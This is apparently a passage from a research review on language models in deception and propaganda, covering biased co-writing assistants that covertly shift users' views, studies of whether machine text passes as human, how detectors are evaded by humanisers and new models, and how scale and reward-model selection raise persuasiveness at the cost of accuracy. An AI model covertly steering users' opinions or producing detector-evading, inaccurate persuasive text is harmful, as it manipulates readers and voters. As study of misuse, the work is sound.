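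The work does not seem to have needed the best models available either. These users had Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos models. Better models might make fewer translation errors, but news reports are short and follow a set form, so sub-editing them leaves limited room for improvement. An improvement that an honest editor would want, such as better flagging of unverified claims, can even hinder a propagandist. In an operation tied to Russian state media, the model marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

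### When the suggestions change the writer's mind

The owner of a co-writing interface can do harm even if every user is honest, by setting the model to favour one side of an issue. This can influence both what people write and what they come to believe. An accidental bias may have the same effect on the writer, but it is not misuse in the sense used here.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,506 people in the United States. Each wrote at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote without help, 508 received suggestions from GPT-3 that favoured social media, and 491 received suggestions from it that opposed social media. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it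 word by word.

To bias the model, Jakesch and colleagues placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). The model still tended to adopt the opposite view when a participant argued strongly for it, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue the assistant's side. The average difference from the unassisted group was half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average assisted writer was at about the 69th percentile of the unassisted group.

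Haste explains part of this difference but not all. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds differed most from the unassisted group, but those who took four to six minutes still differed by d = 0.34. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model.

The effect on people's opinions was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without help, a difference of d = 0.22. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by d = 0.19. Because the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, simply having an assistant cannot explain the result. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the model contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

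The study by Jakesch and colleagues covered one session on one topic, chosen because few people hold fixed views on it. They expected the change in opinion to fade. They also did not measure people's opinions before the task, so they had to ask afterwards what people used to think.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, addressed some of these weaknesses in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the first experiment had 1,485 participants write about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, others read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a third group had no help. The suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a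 five-point scale compared with no help, and had a larger effect than the list. Writing alongside the model seems to make its arguments more persuasive.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, which suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to change someone's opinion. But people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the average person in the unassisted group, so the result may partly reflect that difference.

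The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, again moved towards its side, while the others did not move. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

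Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that to change the result of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they wrote, and nobody yet knows whether the change in opinion lasts until they vote.

### How writers come to react to suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how a biased writing assistant influences its users. It draws on interviews with 19 people who wrote with such an assistant and then discussed a replay of their session, reconstructed from the program's logs. Judging from the interviews, the influence appears to happen in three steps. First, a suggestion draws the writer's attention away from a half-formed thought. As one participant put it, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether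 to agree with the suggestion, and often keeps it because it is not wrong, even if the writer had meant to say something else. Finally, the writer adds a personal example or changes a few words, which makes the idea feel like the writer's own. Some participants who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, so it still affected what they wrote about.

Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

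Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures do not independently confirm its results. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. For text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

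Some of this association must come from writers influencing the model, because it continues whatever they have begun. A person who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence that the assistant influenced writers, because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch.

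### Would better suggestions have more influence?

None of these experiments varied the quality of the model alone. Williams-Ceci and colleagues moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but they also changed the topics and the way they measured opinion, so we can't tell from the two results what effect the model had. Lee and colleagues varied GPT-3's randomness rather than its quality, and weren't trying to change anyone's views. A clean test would randomly assign people to a weaker or a stronger model, with the same topic, slant and interface, and measure their opinions before and some weeks after.

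Bhat and colleagues' interviews give some reason to expect a stronger effect from a better model. Several participants accepted suggestions because the prose was good, "whether it's negative or positive", as one put it. Another took the polished sentences as a sign of expertise and, after about four of them, began accepting suggestions without reading to the end. Those who resisted often complained about quality, and a better model would remove some of their reasons to refuse. A trained writer found that the suggestions didn't fit the structure of the piece, and another participant thought them unoriginal.

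A better model might also be easier for the owner to control. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of GPT-3's suggestions took the intended side when they were complete sentences, but only 62% did when they finished a sentence the participant had started. A model that could finish a writer's sentence while still supporting the owner's view would expose people to more of the intended argument, perhaps less noticeably.

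On the other hand, if merely reading a suggestion is enough to shift opinion, much of the effect may come from showing someone a plausible idea at the right moment. GPT-3 could already do that, so better prose would add little. A model that is better at predicting what the writer wants to say would also influence the writer's opinion less, unless its owner steered it. GPT-3 needed a second hidden instruction because it kept agreeing with the participants.

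A better tool can increase the total harm by attracting more users, even if each writer is no easier to influence. The owner of a popular writing tool can reach all of its users by changing one hidden instruction, unlike a fraudster, who has to find each victim.

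## Passing as human: quality, scale and readers' ability to tell

A deceiver gains in two ways when nobody can tell that a machine wrote a text. In the decision model described earlier, a message that passes as human has a higher chance of success, s. If platforms and investigators can't recognise it either, the deceiver is also less likely to be caught, which lowers the expected penalty, d. These gains depend on different readers. A victim usually reads a message once, unaided and not expecting a machine, while a platform can run software over everything an account has posted.

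Passing as human matters more for some deceptions than for others. Messages from a fake constituent, reviewer or romantic partner have to seem written by a person, but messages from a fake bank don't, because real banks send machine-written letters too.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355M model in May, the 774M model in August and the largest in November, which gave researchers time to study each model before the next came out.

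Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch studied how credible people found the output. They hand-picked the most readable continuations of a New York Times article. Readers found those from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles from the newspaper.

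Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without the hand-picking. Each model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The ratings, combined into a score from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. When OpenAI released the largest model, it wrote that this small gain had made it "more inclined" to do so, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

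The scores partly support that decision. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. However, 200 readers per model are too few to rule out a larger difference, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more readers. An average may also be the wrong measure, because a propagandist can throw away the bad stories. Nineteen readers gave the largest model full marks, compared with 14 for the next largest. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories, though a difference of five readers in 200 could easily be due to chance.

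The study was also narrow, because every story began from the same sentence and readers rated credibility instead of guessing who the author was. No reader suggested in their comments that the author might not be human, not even one who complained that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

OpenAI's better argument was that releasing GPT-2 would add little risk because others had already replicated it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. The credibility scores could support a decision about GPT-2, but they were a poor guide to models 100 times larger, such as GPT-3.

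### The GPT-3 experiment and its floor

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people could tell generated news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. Around 80 Americans per model read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The researchers measured accuracy as the share of correct answers, excluding "don't knows".

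Readers judging whether a person or a model wrote an article were right 86% of the time when the model was a deliberately poor control. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest ordinary model, between 60% and 68% for the next five, 55% for the one with 13 billion parameters and 52% for the full GPT-3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was similar for longer articles of about 500 words, at 52% for GPT-3 and 88% for the control. Accuracy varied widely between individual GPT-3 articles, from 12% for the most convincing, about a split in the United Methodist Church, to 61% for the least convincing.

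This test can't show whether later models are better at passing as human. Once readers are close to guessing, a better model can lower their accuracy by only about two more points, to 50%. Brown and colleagues noted that accuracy could still fall below 50% if a model's articles were consistently more impressive than human ones. That would show that readers have the wrong idea of how people write. A deceiver could exploit this, but the score would no longer measure how closely the model imitates a person.

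Ordinary readers have stayed close to chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether strangers' self-descriptions were written by a human or a machine, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, lists a study in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

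Two recent studies of news readers fit this pattern, though both used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between human and machine text, even when a small open-weight model wrote the machine text. However, about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human-written ones. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), by the same researchers, reports 58% accuracy on machine text among 504 people. People who took 34 seconds or less to judge an item were right about its origin 48% of the time, and slower ones 56% of the time. Most people scrolling through a feed are probably closer to the faster group.

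### Passing as human in conversation

Conversation is a harder test than a short article, because the reader can ask questions. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. If the interrogator can't tell them apart, they should pick the machine half the time.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. ELIZA's low score shows that most interrogators were paying attention.

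Both of the newer models were told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama won 38%, so GPT-4.5 did better than Llama only with the persona. A deceiver can write such an instruction in a few minutes, so a test of a model's default behaviour may greatly underestimate how well it can pass as human.

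Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added 396 15-minute games. GPT-5 won 59% of them, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. We can't conclude that GPT-5 was worse at this than GPT-4.5, because the games were longer and the participants were different. But Llama 3.1, released in 2024, did almost as well as GPT-5, so a year of progress made little visible difference here.

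The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 77% for GPT-4o after five minutes. Jones and Bergen give the same figure for a version of the test that is easier for the model, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and has no human to compare it with. This version is closer to the situation of a fraud victim, who also talks to one stranger at a time.

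Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Few people would type nonsense to a new acquaintance. Victims also have less reason to be suspicious than the interrogators, who knew that one of their partners was a machine.

### Readers who know the style

Some readers are far better than average at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or machines. Half came from American publications, and models given the same titles wrote the rest. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles but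 also flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% and flagged only 3–4% of the human articles.

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on one of the 300 articles. It remained almost perfect when the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or "humanise" them (rewrite them to remove signs of a machine). The experts looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-experts tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine.

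Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro and none of the humanised o1-pro articles. This expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Five people are a very small sample, but their success is unlikely to be just luck, because Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for having a similar background to the first, and all four did well.

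These readers did well, whereas frequent chatbot users did no better than others in Jones and Bergen's games. The most likely reason is the kind of text. A model's habits are easier to spot in an article of several hundred words than in a Turing test chat message, which had at most 300 characters and came from a model imitating a slangy teenager. The two groups' experience also differed, since using a chatbot is different from editing its prose for a living.

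GPT-4o writes better than GPT-3, yet experienced readers easily identify its text as machine-written, while ordinary readers fail to identify either model's text. Whether text is detectable therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. A model can become a better writer and still keep a style that readers familiar with it recognize.

### What automatic detectors catch

In 2019, OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew. Solaiman and colleagues had some evidence for this, since a simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% accurate on text from the largest. Their best detector was about 95% accurate, which they considered too low for it to be used alone. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

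For example, suppose a platform receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so people wrote more than four in five of the posts it flags.

The best detectors now meet that standard on some kinds of text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including news, essays and fiction, in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. At Gemini's rates, the platform in the example would catch 9,700 of the machine-written posts and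 falsely accuse about 100 people.

Progress in general-purpose models has improved detection. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and skill at detection. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. OpenAI's expectation has not held for unedited text, because the detectors have improved along with the generators.

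Detectors do worse on models that are new to them. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier versions and tested them on the next one, allowing 1% false alarms. In 18 of 20 cases, the detector caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But it caught only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although it falsely flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

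These failures seem to come from unfamiliarity more than from better writing. Detectors did worst when they were trained on one model and tested on another with a very different vocabulary, and they failed whichever of the two they were trained on. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4, a much weaker model. A deceiver who adopts a new model early may therefore escape detection for a while, usually until detectors are trained on its writing. That training only partly worked for Muse-Glimmer, as a single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of its rewrites.

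### How editing changes the odds

Most detection studies test unedited model output, but a propagandist can edit it. Results for texts that combine human and machine work are much less consistent. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading general-purpose models in Desai and colleagues' study detected the machine's contribution 77–81% of the time. Some of those edits changed as few as 2% of the words, so missing them hardly matters.

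*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of scientific abstracts that a model had lightly edited, while GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38–49%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine-written abstracts that a humaniser had rewritten. But Russell and colleagues had found that Pangram caught at least 90% of humanised articles, so the detection rate evidently depends heavily on the humaniser and the kind of text.

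A platform could catch more edited text by acting on weaker signs, but it would accuse more innocent people. Detectors often have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly machine-written. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as detections.

There is less evidence about editing by hand. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that software would check for AI. When 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, they picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. Taking a little care seems to make text slightly more likely to pass as human, though 21 writers is a very small sample.

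Complete rewriting works much better. When people retold a model's ideas in their own words, the best detectors correctly classified the prose as human almost every time. Some models could still identify the ideas as machine-generated, but their success rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Claude Fable 5.2. The main drawback for a propagandist is that rewriting everything by hand undoes most of the labour saving.

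A platform can find a campaign even if it recognises only a few of the texts. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that an existing detector missed most of its output but almost never flagged human writing. They pointed out that even one or two flags in 100 posts from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion. If a detector catches only 2% of machine-written posts and falsely flags 0.01% of human ones, an account with 1,000 machine-written posts will get about 20 flags, while an honest account of the same size will usually get none. Platforms can also check for signs that better prose does not hide, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address.

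### What better models could still add

Detection works best on several hundred words of unedited text, when the reader has practice or uses an up-to-date detector. A platform, journal or newspaper can arrange these conditions, but a person reading a short message from a stranger usually can't. GPT-3 was already good enough in 2020 to pass as human to that person. Further improvement can still make such a message more relevant or persuasive, but it can make the message almost no more likely to seem human.

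A deceiver has more to gain against experts and detectors, but a more generally capable model won't necessarily help. Experts and detectors recognise generated text by its style, and someone could train a small model to write differently without making it more intelligent. The POLARIS experiment with short stories showed that this training can be cheap. Detectors would then need examples of the new style, and they might not get enough if the model were private and used by only one group.

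Further gains in general capability will probably matter most in long relationships and in impersonating someone the victim knows. Jones and Bergen suggest testing conversations of an hour or more, which would give a better idea of how models would perform in a lengthy fraud. For impersonation there is only a small pilot, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that imitated one of them from ten years of private messages, and had that person's friends and colleagues chat with it. When the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be that person, these judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real person, they chose it in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but another study the paper cites found that imitations of this kind fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances.

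## Persuasion: what model size adds and what training adds

A message that passes as human still has to change what its reader thinks or does. In the decision model, a more persuasive message has a higher chance of success, s. Since 2021, researchers have measured how persuasive generated text is by asking people how much they agree with a claim, with and without reading the text. Most of these experiments are about politics, so their results apply more to propaganda than to fraud. Phishing success rates are better evidence for fraud.

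### Real propaganda against GPT-3

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by or for Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style, then had it write three versions.

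In December 2021, 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with the main claims of the six articles, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each person read articles on two of the topics. Their answers on the other four, which they had not read about, served as a baseline.

Of the people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 did slightly worse partly because two of its 18 articles never made the claim. When the researchers left those two out, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically similar to the figure for the real propaganda.

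The researchers also edited the prompt as a fluent English speaker might, stating the claim plainly and correcting the example articles. Agreement then reached 46.4%. When they used the edited prompt and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda.

The last figure probably overstates what a human–machine team could do, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which draft was best or pay for a similar survey. People may not be good at guessing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants read several machine-written drafts and picked the one they thought most persuasive. The chosen drafts did no better than unselected ones. Throwing out articles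 that miss their point is much easier, but is only needed while the model still makes such mistakes.

*Generative propaganda* also provides some evidence from a real campaign. It examines DC Weekly, a propaganda site that began using AI tools partway through the period studied. The researchers showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. According to Dolan (2025), the site published much more once it had the tools, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive, though they do not seem to have become more persuasive either.

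### Model size and the single message

The propaganda experiment tested only GPT-3, so it could not show whether a larger model would persuade more people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested 24 models. Twenty-two were open-weight models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained all 22 to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples, so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, among the best commercial models of the time.

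The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words, three per model on each of ten US policy issues. The researchers then recruited 25,982 American adults, who read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing, and rated their agreement with a policy. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the effect rose only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Multiplying the number of parameters by about 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm) added 1.26 points. On this trend, a tenfold increase from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, and gaining another 2.9 takes a model with 700 billion.

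Even this line may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), the published version of the study, compared several curves, and the best fit was one that levels off. It assumed that the commercial models had 300 billion parameters, since the companies had not disclosed the real number. If the curve holds, a model ten times that size would be less than one point more persuasive, and one 100 times that size would be 1.25 points more persuasive.

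The curve is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and several curves fitted the data almost equally well. A power law fitted slightly worse and implied a gain of perhaps five points, which could decide a close election.

The researchers also looked into why larger models did better. The only feature that predicted persuasiveness was whether the model had done what it was asked. Message length, readability, and the amount of moral or emotional language did not predict it. To measure whether a model had done its task, the researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the right side. Models that averaged two points or less did not persuade anyone, while those close to three did. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero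 and was no longer statistically significant.

This fits the GPT-3 results, where two articles that missed the point accounted for much of the gap with real propaganda. It is also a reason to expect larger models to be little more persuasive, because the commercial models already had perfect scores. But the researchers did not assign coherence at random, so it may only be correlated with some unmeasured quality that makes larger models persuasive.

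### The scaling line for conversation

A short message may be too brief to reveal how persuasive a large model can be, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults either discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models or were in a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations had to last at least two turns and could run to ten, and they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

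The researchers measured scale by the computation used in training, which takes account of both the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. They fitted a straight line to the models' effects on opinion, with the logarithm of computation on the horizontal axis. Its slope was 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The expected gain from moving to a larger model is therefore

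gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation).

Doubling the computation used to train a model adds about 0.5 points to how far it moves opinion, using ten times as much adds 1.59, and using 100 times as much adds about 3.2. If a leading model moved opinion by 10 points, a successor trained with 100 times as much computation should move it by about 13.

The line was just as clear among the open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically, where each tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the slope was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The most persuasive commercial model was one of the smaller ones. The last column of the table below shows what the line predicts starting from the older version of GPT-4o. The computation figures come from outside estimates.

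| Model | Training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Measured effect (points) | Effect predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 | 9.80 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 | 10.35 |

In a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. The two are thought to be equal in scale, so the difference presumably comes from post-training. According to the line relating persuasiveness to scale, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain from scale alone.

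This also explains why the association with scale was so unreliable among commercial models. Each company uses its own secret post-training methods, so a comparison between GPT-4o and Grok-3 mixes the effects of scale and post-training. If post-training happens to make a smaller model more persuasive, the slope flattens or even reverses. The interval is also wide enough to include the overall slope of 1.59, because there were only a few commercial models. Scale may well make commercial models more persuasive too, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

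Other comparisons of commercial models give conflicting results, perhaps for the same reason. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, though it had few studies of each. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and how well they persuaded in conversations on nine controversial topics. This correlation is compatible with the British results, since post-training can make a model more capable without making it larger.

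### Training a model to choose the persuasive reply

OpenAI has not said what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive, so the researchers tried two methods of their own on open-weight models. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made the model only 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

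The second method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the open-weight model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system used the one that the reward model scored as most persuasive. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

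GPT-4o was trained with about 50 times as much computation as the small Llama model. On the scaling line, that difference corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 points, so choosing among replies made up for roughly all of that gap.

The reward model selects the best reply, much as the researchers in the GPT-3 experiment picked the best of three articles. It does this before each reply is sent, which no human editor could do for thousands of conversations at once. It helped commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average. The researchers who tested it suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so there is less to choose between.

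Imitation may still work under other conditions. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, while further training on preferences between arguments added nothing. The two studies used different data and training methods, so it is not yet clear which method is best for a small model.

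### Conversation, personal details and facts

Conversation increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in computation did. In the British experiments, some people read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, a difference of 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 52% and 3.60 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

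Results from smaller studies are mixed on whether conversation is more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Participants in that study chatted for six turns, according to Noels and colleagues, so the length of the conversation probably does not explain the difference in results. The British experiments were much larger and could detect smaller effects, but they do not show that every kind of chatbot conversation is more persuasive than a well-written message.

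Personalisation added little to persuasion in the British experiments, although many people have feared that models would persuade by tailoring their arguments to each person. The researchers tested three methods: putting the participant's opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones.

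However, Noels and colleagues describe live debates in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but significantly more persuasive when it had a few personal details about the person it was debating. All of these studies concern political opinions. Someone impersonating a victim's bank or nephew needs personal details to be believed at all, so such details may matter much more in fraud.

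In the British experiments, instructing models to give people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories was less effective than giving facts, and appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than giving the model no strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

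The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the proportion was 62% when it was told to rely on facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. Its accuracy was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models by only about two points.

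The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that packs in as many factual claims as possible probably runs out of true ones. An honest campaign would have to spend time checking the output or accept fewer claims and less persuasion, while a propagandist who doesn't mind the errors can skip the checking.

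The researchers also looked at the combinations of model, instructions and training that, by their analysis, should be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Newer models and the limits of the experiments

Two large studies published in 2026 tested newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had Americans talk to chatbots about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the British ones. In the second of two experiments, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5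 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. The instruction to rely on facts, copied from the British experiments, helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-5, without special instructions, often urged people to take a concrete step, and that such conversations tended to change more minds. A method of persuasion that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

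Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the models in their first experiment beat real campaign advertisements, while an older Claude model in an earlier study had only matched them. On immigration, the chatbots gained 20.3 points and a 30-to-60-second advertisement gained 13.5. But their two experiments can't show how much newer models have improved, because the second also changed whom the chatbots tried to persuade. Grok 4 was in both and had a smaller effect in the second.

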